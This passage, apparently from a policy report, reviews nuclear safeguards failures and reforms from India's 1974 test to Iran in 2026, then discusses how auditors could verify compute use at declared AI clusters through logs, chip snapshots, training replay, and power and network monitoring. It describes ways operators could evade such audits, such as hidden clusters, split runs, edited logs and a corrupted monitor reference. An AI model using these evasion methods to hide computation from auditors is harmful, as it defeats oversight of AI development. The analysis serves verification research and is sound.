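They also faulted the use of satellite photographs, because analysts had requested particular pictures but nobody had then asked the photographic interpretation centre to examine them. The National Security Archive infers that the pictures covered the Thar Desert. The detailed discussion remains secret, so it is impossible to know whether a careful look would have revealed the test site. A 1976 review found that the 1974 recommendations had made little difference.

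### How plutonium can disappear into the accounts

Even regular checks of the Trombay plant's books might have missed the material for one bomb. On the day of the test, Schneider sent a cable quoting a 1972 opinion of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and cover it up as "scrap or processing losses".

Reprocessing always loses some plutonium. A little stays on the metal casing of the fuel, some leaves with the liquid waste and some sticks to the inside of tanks and pipes. The exact amount entering the plant is also unknown, because a reactor's power record gives only an estimate. Inspectors normally get their starting figure by measuring the volume of dissolved fuel in a tank and analysing samples to find the plutonium concentration. An error in either measurement carries through to the final balance.

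At a plant that receives 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, a typical measurement error of 1% is 0.1 kilograms. If inspectors investigate only gaps of more than three times that error, an operator could remove about 0.3 kilograms a year without prompting an investigation, and would need 27 years to collect 8 kilograms. With an error of 5%, the operator could remove 1.5 kilograms a year and collect 8 kilograms in a little over five years. The Trombay plant ran for about seven or eight years before it stopped in 1972. Inspectors who added up the yearly results might still notice that the gaps always went in the same direction, although a badly calibrated instrument could produce the same pattern.

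Larger plants are harder to check. One that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

At a plant as small as Trombay, recording false losses would have been easier than hiding a diversion within measurement error. Recorded losses count as removals in the material balance, so an operator who diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium and records it as waste has nothing unaccounted for. If the plant had processed 100 kilograms in total, the recorded loss would have been 8%, which is high, but an outsider could not easily have ruled it out for a new plant without measuring the waste. The Control Board's opinion therefore seems reasonable as a description of what India could have done. India had no need to falsify the plant's accounts, because no outside body audited them.

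### What wider safeguards would have found

The table compares three arrangements that might have applied to CIRUS from the start.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could have established | What they could still have missed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards at CIRUS alone | The reactor's power, the fuel removed, its short irradiation and its transfer to the plant | How much plutonium the plant separated and what happened to it | Mostly documented, since Canadian inspectors found the short irradiation in 1968 |
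| Safeguards that followed CIRUS fuel into the plant | The amount separated, the remaining stock and any large removal | Small removals, false losses, weapon design and the test site | Rights of entry documented in the Tarapur and Rajasthan agreements; detection inferred |
| Comprehensive safeguards | The same, with a duty to declare plutonium from every source | Material India failed to declare, weapon design and the test site | Legal duties documented; detection inferred |

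Inspection at CIRUS alone would have given foreign governments little new information. It would mainly have made their information more regular. India could not have stopped supplying the figures in 1970 without the IAEA noticing, and a refusal to cooperate would have given the agency something definite to report.

Safeguards that followed the fuel into the plant would have made a much larger difference, provided that the agreement covered Indian uranium as well as Canadian. Otherwise, India could have argued that plutonium from its own rods was exempt. If the agreement covered both, the operators would have had to falsify their accounts or remove the plutonium openly. If they had separated the material for the device by 1972, inspectors might have noticed its removal months or years before the explosion.

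India might still have defended openly removing the plutonium as preparation for a peaceful explosion. Under the agreements of that period, inspectors could have reported where the plutonium had gone and left governments to argue over whether the removal was a violation. Comprehensive safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have settled the question, because the treaty's ban also covers peaceful explosives.

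But India had refused to join that treaty and might have rejected strict terms for CIRUS as well. It was also developing other sources of plutonium. The August 1972 estimate forecast that two Indian-built power reactors not under safeguards would start up between 1977 and 1980 and produce enough plutonium for 50 to 70 bombs a year. Stricter safeguards on CIRUS might therefore have delayed an Indian test by several years without preventing it.

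### Why there was no finding and no timely response

IAEA inspectors reported nothing about the 1974 plutonium because they had no right to enter the reactor that made it or the plant that separated it. Neither a clearer ban on peaceful nuclear explosives nor better American intelligence would have given them access.

Some governments already knew about the plutonium, so the lack of a right to inspect is a poor explanation for their behaviour. Part of their difficulty was that India had not yet broken any rule it accepted. Stockpiling weapons-grade plutonium was lawful, and India believed that using it for a peaceful explosion was lawful too. In *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), the State Department told its embassy that India might adopt its own interpretation of the agreements, which would put the United States in a "very awkward situation". To act before a test, a supplier would have had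 to punish India for something it had not yet done, based on a definition India disputed.

The low priority given to intelligence on India's nuclear program better explains why the test came as a surprise. It explains why nobody examined the photographs or followed up Pinajian's suspicions, and why reporting declined just as India was completing its preparations. The Nixon administration was preoccupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. In July 1972, Henry Kissinger requested a study of how to respond to an Indian test, but it went no further after reaching him that September.

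Earlier warning would have given the United States more time to object, but objections probably would not have changed India's decision. According to the August estimate, American pressure would probably backfire. Under the nuclear agreements, Washington's greatest leverage was the enriched uranium for Tarapur, but according to the legal annex, if Washington withheld it, India might refuse to pay $15 million owed for fuel and $73 million on the loan for the power station. Sisco suggested trying to influence India before a test but noted that poor relations made this difficult. If India tested anyway, the State Department was inclined to express public displeasure and end only the nuclear and space cooperation that might directly help India build weapons or the means to deliver them.

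## Later nuclear cases: what inspectors missed and how the rules changed

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974, three days before India's test. It required Iran to declare all its nuclear material, a duty that Iraq, North Korea and Syria also accepted. India never accepted it, so its case is poor evidence of how well inspectors find what a state leaves out. The other four states each hid something they had promised to declare, which makes their cases more useful for judging this.

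| State | Agreement in force | What inspectors did not know about | What first exposed it | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1972 | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | The 1991 Gulf War, a defector and the inspections that followed | About nine years |
| North Korea | April 1992 | Extra rounds of plutonium separation | Samples from a declared plant, with help from foreign intelligence | About three years |
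| Iran | May 1974 | Imported uranium, centrifuge tests and a plant under construction at Natanz | An exile group's announcement in August 2002 | About 17 years for the centrifuge work, one or two for Natanz |
| Syria | 1992 | A reactor near Deir el-Zour | Israeli and American intelligence; Israel bombed it in September 2007 | About six years, mostly construction |

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Inspectors checked reactor fuel about twice a year at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and Baker notes that Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to declared ones. Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method American scientists had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. In a magnetic field, uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve than the heavier uranium-238 ions, so engineers can collect the two separately. Because the machines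 ran on uranium from outside the stock that inspectors counted, the accounts for the reactor fuel still balanced.

Until April 1991, inspectors in Iraq had worked mostly at agreed points inside declared buildings, although the agreement formally covered all of the country's nuclear material. That month, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying them away.

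Baker collects experts' explanations for this gap and warns that the experts usually cite little evidence. The negotiators of the early 1970s seem to have expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that a complete fuel cycle was too difficult for most states, that governments would not let inspectors roam, and that inspectors had no good way to find a hidden plant. The first assumption proved wrong in Iraq, where foreign intelligence agencies also missed much of the programme.

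In Syria, intelligence agencies found the site, but the IAEA learned of it only after Israel had destroyed it. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors collected particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

Inspectors took much longer to find a large stock of uranium in the same province. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and inspectors visited several Syrian sites in August 2026 (ABC News, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). At a newly declared site, they found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal (Associated Press, *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour*, 2026). This was more than seven times the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the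 IAEA treats as a significant quantity. A week later, the agency's Board of Governors unanimously closed an investigation that had lasted almost two decades. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past*, attributes the reactor's construction to North Korea.

Iran's failure to declare Natanz earlier was not a clear-cut breach of safeguards rules. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant there, and inspectors first saw it in February 2003. Under the rule Iran then followed, a state normally had to supply design information at least 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Natanz had not reached that stage, so Iran could argue that it did not yet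 have to declare the building to the agency.

Iran had certainly broken the agreement elsewhere. In 1991 it imported nearly two tonnes of uranium from China without reporting it, and later fed some of it into test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop. Iran renovated the building before letting inspectors in, but laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium on cloths the inspectors had wiped over surfaces there. Iran then admitted the tests in October 2003.

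### How samples exposed North Korea

North Korea is the strongest example in favor of inspecting declared sites, because inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium at a plant the government had opened to them. In May 1992, the government told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors then visited the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and took swipe samples from its equipment, as well as samples of plutonium and waste.

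Laboratories could date the plutonium because reactor plutonium always includes some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium. A fresh batch therefore starts with almost none, and after *t* years

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, every sample taken in mid-1992 should have given a ratio of about 10%. Instead, the samples fell into groups that pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Analysts needed several samples because a mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 could look like a single batch from 1990.

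The mix of plutonium isotopes provided a second check. It depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and for any one batch of fuel it is the same in the finished plutonium as in the waste. At Yongbyon the mix in the waste did not match the mix in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. The waste therefore had to come from making other plutonium, and making the presented plutonium had to have left other waste.

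Neither method could establish how much was missing. Outside estimates ran from well under a kilogram to more than ten, and inspectors needed to examine more waste to narrow that range. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste stores in North Korea, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to see them. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker credits the inspectors with the discovery but adds that tips from governments helped them conclude that North Korea was probably hiding facilities.

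The method worked because North Korea had done its undeclared reprocessing in a declared building. A separate plant with its own fuel might have left no trace in that building. Iraq was an intermediate case, because its enrichment work at Tuwaitha was next door to declared buildings. Particles travel on clothes and through ventilation, so samples from the declared buildings could well have exposed that work before 1991, but inspectors were not yet taking such samples routinely.

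### How suppliers and the IAEA changed the rules

Exporters made the earliest reforms after India's test. In 1975 seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, contain a "trigger list" of nuclear goods. A member should export these goods only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them and promises not to use them for any nuclear explosive device.

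Iraq had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore added controls on dual-use items such as precision machine tools, which have both nuclear and other uses. It also made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply for every buyer except the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. The 1978 rules had required inspection only of the imported items and what they produced.

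The IAEA found that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and ask for design information earlier, though it had not been using these powers. A state that follows the revised design rule must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, which would have covered Natanz.

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth. A laboratory then picks out single particles, some about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains almost the same share of uranium-235 everywhere, so one particle at 20% is hard to explain away, although an operator may claim it arrived on second-hand equipment. Iran made this claim about some of its particles, and the IAEA found it plausible for some of those.

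Inspectors needed new consent from each state to go beyond declared sites. In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement for this, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, though a state that cannot admit them may offer a nearby location or another way to settle the question.

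Baker explains why the extra reporting helps even if a state lies. Because states must report centrifuge workshops, inspectors who find an unreported one have found a violation, not just grounds for suspicion. The violation is a serious one, since states rarely have an innocent reason to hide such a place.

IAEA analysts now also evaluate each state as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, trade data, satellite images and scientific publications, and look for inconsistencies, such as a mine that produces more uranium than the declared plants use. They then adjust the state's inspections accordingly. A country without a reprocessing plant, for example, might receive fewer checks on its used fuel and more on its enrichment. By the end of 2017 the agency had written tailored inspection plans for 62 states.

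Baker concludes that the IAEA still identifies suspected secret sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. At declared sites, the IAEA plans its measurements to give a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material, but Baker found no comparably systematic process for undeclared sites. Intelligence agencies gain credibility in return, because other governments are more likely to accept a finding from the IAEA than from a rival's spies.

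### Which reforms would have applied to India

The supplier rules of 1978 would have made the most difference to India. If they had existed in 1956, Canada could not have exported the CIRUS reactor, and the United States could not have supplied the reactor's heavy water, without outside inspection and an express ban on explosive use. Both conditions would also have covered the reactor's plutonium at the Trombay reprocessing plant. But the rules apply only to new sales, and CIRUS closed in 2010 without ever coming under IAEA safeguards.

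Under the 1992 condition, India would have faced a harder choice between opening its entire programme to inspectors and building a reactor without foreign help. It would probably have chosen to build. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the condition, largely at American urging, after India agreed to put more of its civil reactors under safeguards while keeping its military ones outside.

The IAEA's reforms would have contributed little in India's case. The standard Additional Protocol supplements a comprehensive agreement, which India did not have. India has had a protocol in force since 2014, but it mainly covers export reports and gives inspectors no general right to visit other places. Environmental samples from Tarapur would have contained traces of Tarapur's own fuel. A state-wide evaluation would have included the Trombay plant, but the analysts would have had no rule to apply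 to it.

### How good the record is

Reviewing this history, Baker finds that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities under comprehensive agreements without the Additional Protocol, but that the system has had no known major failure where the protocol applied. Baker also observes that no state has developed nuclear weapons while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that none has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under comprehensive safeguards.

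After invading Kuwait in August 1990, however, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. It had to work between inspections, because inspectors would have found the fuel missing. Bombing stopped the project in January 1991, apparently before Iraq had processed any fuel. Whether this counts as an attempt to divert the fuel is debatable, but it suggests that Iraqi planners took the checks on declared fuel seriously.

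The first finding rests on few cases but has a good explanation. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspectors were the first to expose only one of them, North Korea. If these had been seven independent trials, one success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.4% to 58%, so the count alone is weak evidence. But inspectors before 1991 had neither the routine access nor the methods to look for secret plants, so they were unlikely to find many.

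The finding about the Additional Protocol is much weaker, and Baker partly acknowledges this by calling the protocol nearly untested. Iran is the only state Baker lists as having pursued weapons while a protocol was in operation. Inspectors used the protocol there to sample three suspect places and found processed uranium at all of them. That is one success in one case, and a system that caught only one programme in twenty would still have a 5% chance of the same result.

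Even this success came late. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that the three places were part of a programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Finding the remains of old work helps establish that a state lied, but it gives no assurance that inspectors would catch a new programme in time to stop it.

The count omits programmes that nobody discovered. If one other state had secretly pursued weapons under a protocol, the detection rate would fall from 100% to 50%. Baker thinks there are probably few such cases, because states that build weapons for deterrence or prestige want others to know, and new governments often reveal their predecessors' secrets. Syria's new openness fits the second argument. The first applies mainly to programmes that succeed, since a state that gives up early has little that would deter or impress others. Even among the ten states that acquired weapons, Baker counts two,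 Israel and South Africa, that did not announce them promptly.

The absence of known attempts may also mean that the protocol works as a deterrent, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it may never start. But governments choose whether to accept the protocol, and one planning secret work has a good reason to refuse. Deterrence and refusal would both leave few violations among the states that accepted it, so the record cannot be used to tell them apart.

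### Lost access in Iran

Inspectors now know much less about Iran's nuclear sites and material than they once did. Iran never ratified its Additional Protocol, and in February 2021 it stopped applying both the protocol and the revised rule on design information. In June 2022 it removed the cameras the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency could no longer track Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and the IAEA (2025) stated that this knowledge could not be restored. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the centrifuges in a hall, but they have no reliable total to check that count against.

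On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined later that month.

The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency counts as a significant quantity. The agency had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, this material likely survived the June attacks.

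A year later the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was enriching more. Iran had declared 22 facilities, but during the period covered by the June 2026 report inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the tunnels because the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

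Iran and the Western governments disagree about why inspections have not resumed. Iran has said that the attacks make safe access "materially impossible", and in November 2026 it told the agency that talks could not proceed under American threats of further strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in a joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), citing the agency's view that no technical or safety reason now prevents visits. Iran's fear of attack is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, but its safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections for that reason.

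The IAEA can report a problem when it cannot verify a state's declarations, even if it has not proved that the state diverted material. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure. In November, 17 months after Iran declared its enrichment plant at Isfahan, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

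## What an audit of a declared AI cluster can and cannot prove

No international inspectorate audits AI clusters the way the IAEA audits reactors. Knowledge of such audits comes from proposed designs, calculations and small experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to distinguish between declared and undeclared uses, and this distinction gives the auditor four tasks. For each task, the last column of the table gives a violation that could go undetected even if the auditor did that task and those above it perfectly.

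| Task | Main evidence | Violation that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Check that declared jobs ran as described | Logs, saved copies of the model, re-run samples | A truthfully described job that breaks a rule |
| Evaluate the declared models, data and code | Tests of safety and ability | A second job on the same chips that the operator left out |
| Account for all use of known clusters | Chip-hours, power and network measurements | A job on chips the auditor does not know about |
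| Find unknown clusters | Chip tracking, staff, intelligence agencies | Uses too small for the rule to cover |

Even perfect results on the first three tasks do not rule out an unknown cluster. A cluster with its own chips, power and staff can operate without changing anything an auditor can measure at the declared sites, just as an undeclared reactor can if it has its own uranium.

Baker and colleagues add that a cheating operator will choose the kind of violation auditors are least likely to catch. If auditors would catch 95% of violations at known clusters but only 10% of hidden clusters, the operator would build a hidden cluster and face a 10% risk of being caught. An operator could also split a run between known and hidden chips. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it could do 6 × 10^24 unreported FLOP at a known cluster and another 6 × 10^24 on hidden chips, so the whole run would break the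 limit even though neither part would. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking each part against a lower threshold, such as half the legal limit.

### Logs and saved snapshots

The simplest audit starts with the operator's own records. Scheduling software logs which chips ran each job and for how long, and cloud companies also keep billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use these records to calculate each customer's total FLOP, with the same formula that gives the size of a training run. The companies would also have to share information, because a customer could otherwise stay under a limit by spreading work among several of them.

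Logs are easy to collect and would expose careless evasion, but an operator who controls the software can edit them. Bills are harder to falsify when the customer and the cloud company are independent, but a developer that owns its cluster has no such bills.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a record that the operator would find harder to falsify. The scheme has four steps:

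1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners, confirm the serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
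4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot. Inspectors test it by repeating parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

Random selection keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose the auditor wants a 90% chance of catching a run that goes 10^25 FLOP past the threshold, within a stock of 100,000 H100s. At full speed an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the excess takes about 116,000 chip-days, or 3.9% of the stock for 30 days. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which leaves about 95% of chips with at least one after 30 days. A chip picked at random then holds evidence with a probability of 0.039 × 0.95 ≈ 0.037, and the number of inspections *n* follows from

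(1 − 0.037)^n = 0.10, so n ≈ 62

Sixty-two inspections a month is a modest burden for a stock of 100,000 chips. Shavit also estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

These figures depend on the directory. Inspectors cannot select a chip that is missing from it, however many others they examine. Shavit saw this and proposed tracking every advanced chip from the factory onwards. That tracking, rather than the inspection of declared chips, would guard against hidden clusters.

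The scheme also needs firmware that the operator cannot disable, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit found no reliable way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until someone finds one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator allows the auditor to monitor.

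### Re-running sampled work

To test a transcript, the auditor starts from one saved version of the model, repeats the training on the data the operator says it used next, and compares the result with the next saved version. If the operator has falsified 5% of these stretches of training, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. In a run divided into 10,000 stretches, that means repeating about 0.6% of the work.

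Sampling works less well if the operator falsifies only a few crucial points, so Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that use little compute and cover every part of the training run. Researchers have also constructed false transcripts that passed early versions of these checks. Later defences block some of these methods, but nobody has shown that producing a false transcript must take a lot of compute.

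An honest operator can fail the comparison too, because computers round their results. Adding *a* and *b* first and then *c* may give a slightly different answer from adding *b* and *c* first, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. These differences grow over many steps. The auditor can either accept results that are close, which could let a dishonest operator make small changes undetected, or require every machine to calculate in the same order.

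Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) took the stricter course in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 48 H100s in about four weeks. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. But training ran at about 5% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 27% for standard software on the same machines, so it cost roughly five times as much.

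At that rate, a 90-day run would take about 450 days, which no leading developer would accept willingly. The slowdown might be smaller in an audit, because Gensyn wanted identical results on very different kinds of hardware, while an auditor could use the same chips as the operator. But *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed. It also describes cryptographic proofs, which would let an operator prove a calculation without revealing the data, as too computationally demanding for routine large runs.

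Even an exact match shows only that the declared computation produces the declared model. The operator may also have run something else on the same chips, and an auditor needs measurements of the whole cluster to find out.

### Measuring networks and power

One way to measure a cluster is to tap its network cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes simple devices that hash all passing traffic and send the auditor only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The auditor later picks random intervals, and the operator has to produce matching traffic for examination inside a sealed facility. This protects trade secrets and prevents the operator from rewriting the record. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet measured the cost of a full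 system.

How much an audit can prove depends partly on where the taps are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would make it hard to smuggle out a finished model, but would not directly prevent anyone from training one inside. Taps between the chips would reveal more, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. According to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips to make all of that traffic accessible.

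Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a blunter measure, in which groups of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to everything else. The link would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for efficient training across groups.

Electric current is a second source of evidence, and an auditor can measure it without relying on the operator's software. Training draws current in a recognisable pattern because the chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a classifier used physical signals from a chip to separate training from other work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on.

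In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor only on permitted work. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a single Nvidia H200 chip. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training, and detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson inserted among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the monitor depends on a reference recording, and an operator who corrupts that recording can prevent it from detecting hidden training without setting off any alarm during permitted work. Auditors can test the monitor by running a known training job, but this exposes only some of the failures.

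Results for whole buildings come from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a facility's total power draw, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of the eight disguises they tested was effective, and its strongest form concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

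These results are encouraging for a field only a few years old, but they come from single chips, small models and simulated buildings. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, as a government with much to gain would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for monitoring as developers get more ability out of the computing a model does while answering.

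Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on Nvidia A100 chips that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. The same reading could therefore come from very different amounts of work. A power meter alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A real operator might not reach this ceiling, but one schedule constructed in the paper hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions considered, the ceiling fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity.

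### A worked example of compute accounting

Compute accounting combines these methods to check whether declared jobs explain all the computing a known cluster could have done. Take a declared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days at 40% of peak:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the declared jobs account for 95% of this. The remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the output of 5,000 of the chips over the whole period. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the audit could still miss a regulated training run.

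The gap an auditor can tolerate is the threshold divided by the cluster's total output, so larger clusters need more precise accounts. The table assumes 90 days at 40% of peak.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Total computing | Gap that hides 10^25 FLOP | Gap that hides 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 32% | Impossible |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.32% | 3.2% |

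Getting within 3% would be hard with present methods. The auditor can count this cluster's 216 million active chip-hours, but has to assume what share of their peak speed the chips reach to convert those hours into operations. If the auditor assumes 40% and the operator's engineers secretly reach 42%, the chips can do 5% more work than the accounts show. The auditor could allow for this by assuming 50%, but an honest operator at 40% would then seem unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable share for each type of job, and helping honest operators to reach it.

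A power meter would not settle the matter either. The cluster runs at 40% of its peak capacity, so the 5% gap is only 2% of peak. The lowest ceiling that Kimpson and colleagues obtained was 5.9% of capacity. If that held for this cluster, it would leave room for about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10^26. Compute accounting is therefore more promising for catching very large diversions than for enforcing the EU's threshold at the biggest sites.

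Suppose the auditor solves all these problems and explains every operation, so the gap is zero. The operator also runs 10,000 H100-equivalents at an unreported site for the same 90 days at 40% of peak. They perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. The accounts still balance, because the unreported chips appear in neither the computing available nor the computing explained. For the same reason, the material accounts for Tarapur and Rajasthan could balance while CIRUS, which they did not cover, made plutonium.

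### What declared sites can reveal about others

A declared site can still provide clues to an unknown one if the operator moved equipment or people between them. Missing chips are the best of these clues. Suppose the records assign 100,000 chips to a data centre but 8,000 have gone elsewhere. Inspectors who ask to see 30 randomly chosen chips by serial number have a 92% chance of picking at least one that is absent. The missing 8,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak. Chips can also be missing because they failed or were resold, so the operator would need a chance to show where they went. The check works only for chips that were on record at the declared site, so it would miss any that a smuggler supplied directly to the hidden one.

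If an operator split a training run between a declared site and an undeclared one, network records could show large transfers to an address that belongs to no declared site. Backups and deliveries to customers produce similar traffic, so the auditor would need to examine the contents. Staff may also know about the undeclared site. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. But a government could assign a hidden project to a small, carefully chosen team, and automation is reducing the number of people such a project needs.

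How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on how likely a hidden site would be to leave such traces. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that a hidden cluster exists. If such a cluster would disturb the declared records half the time, and honest operators always pass, a clean audit lowers the suspicion to

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If the hidden cluster has its own chips, staff and connections and would never disturb the records, the suspicion stays at 10%.

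The weakest clue is a released model that seems too capable for its declared computing. Scaling laws are observed relationships between the computing used in training and a model's average error in predicting text. An auditor could use them to check whether the declared computing fits the model's performance. Baker and colleagues include this among their supporting checks but call the trends imprecise and possibly valid only in limited settings. Shavit noted that scaling laws could not reliably predict particular abilities, and that even doubling the computing reduces the error only slightly.

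A model can also be surprisingly good for honest reasons. The developer may have found a method that needs a third of the usual computing, used better data, or trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each would make a truthful declaration look too low. An unexpected result might justify questions about how the developer trained the model, but it is poor evidence of a second cluster and doesn't show where one might be. Outsiders also can't test a model that the developer never releases.

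### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

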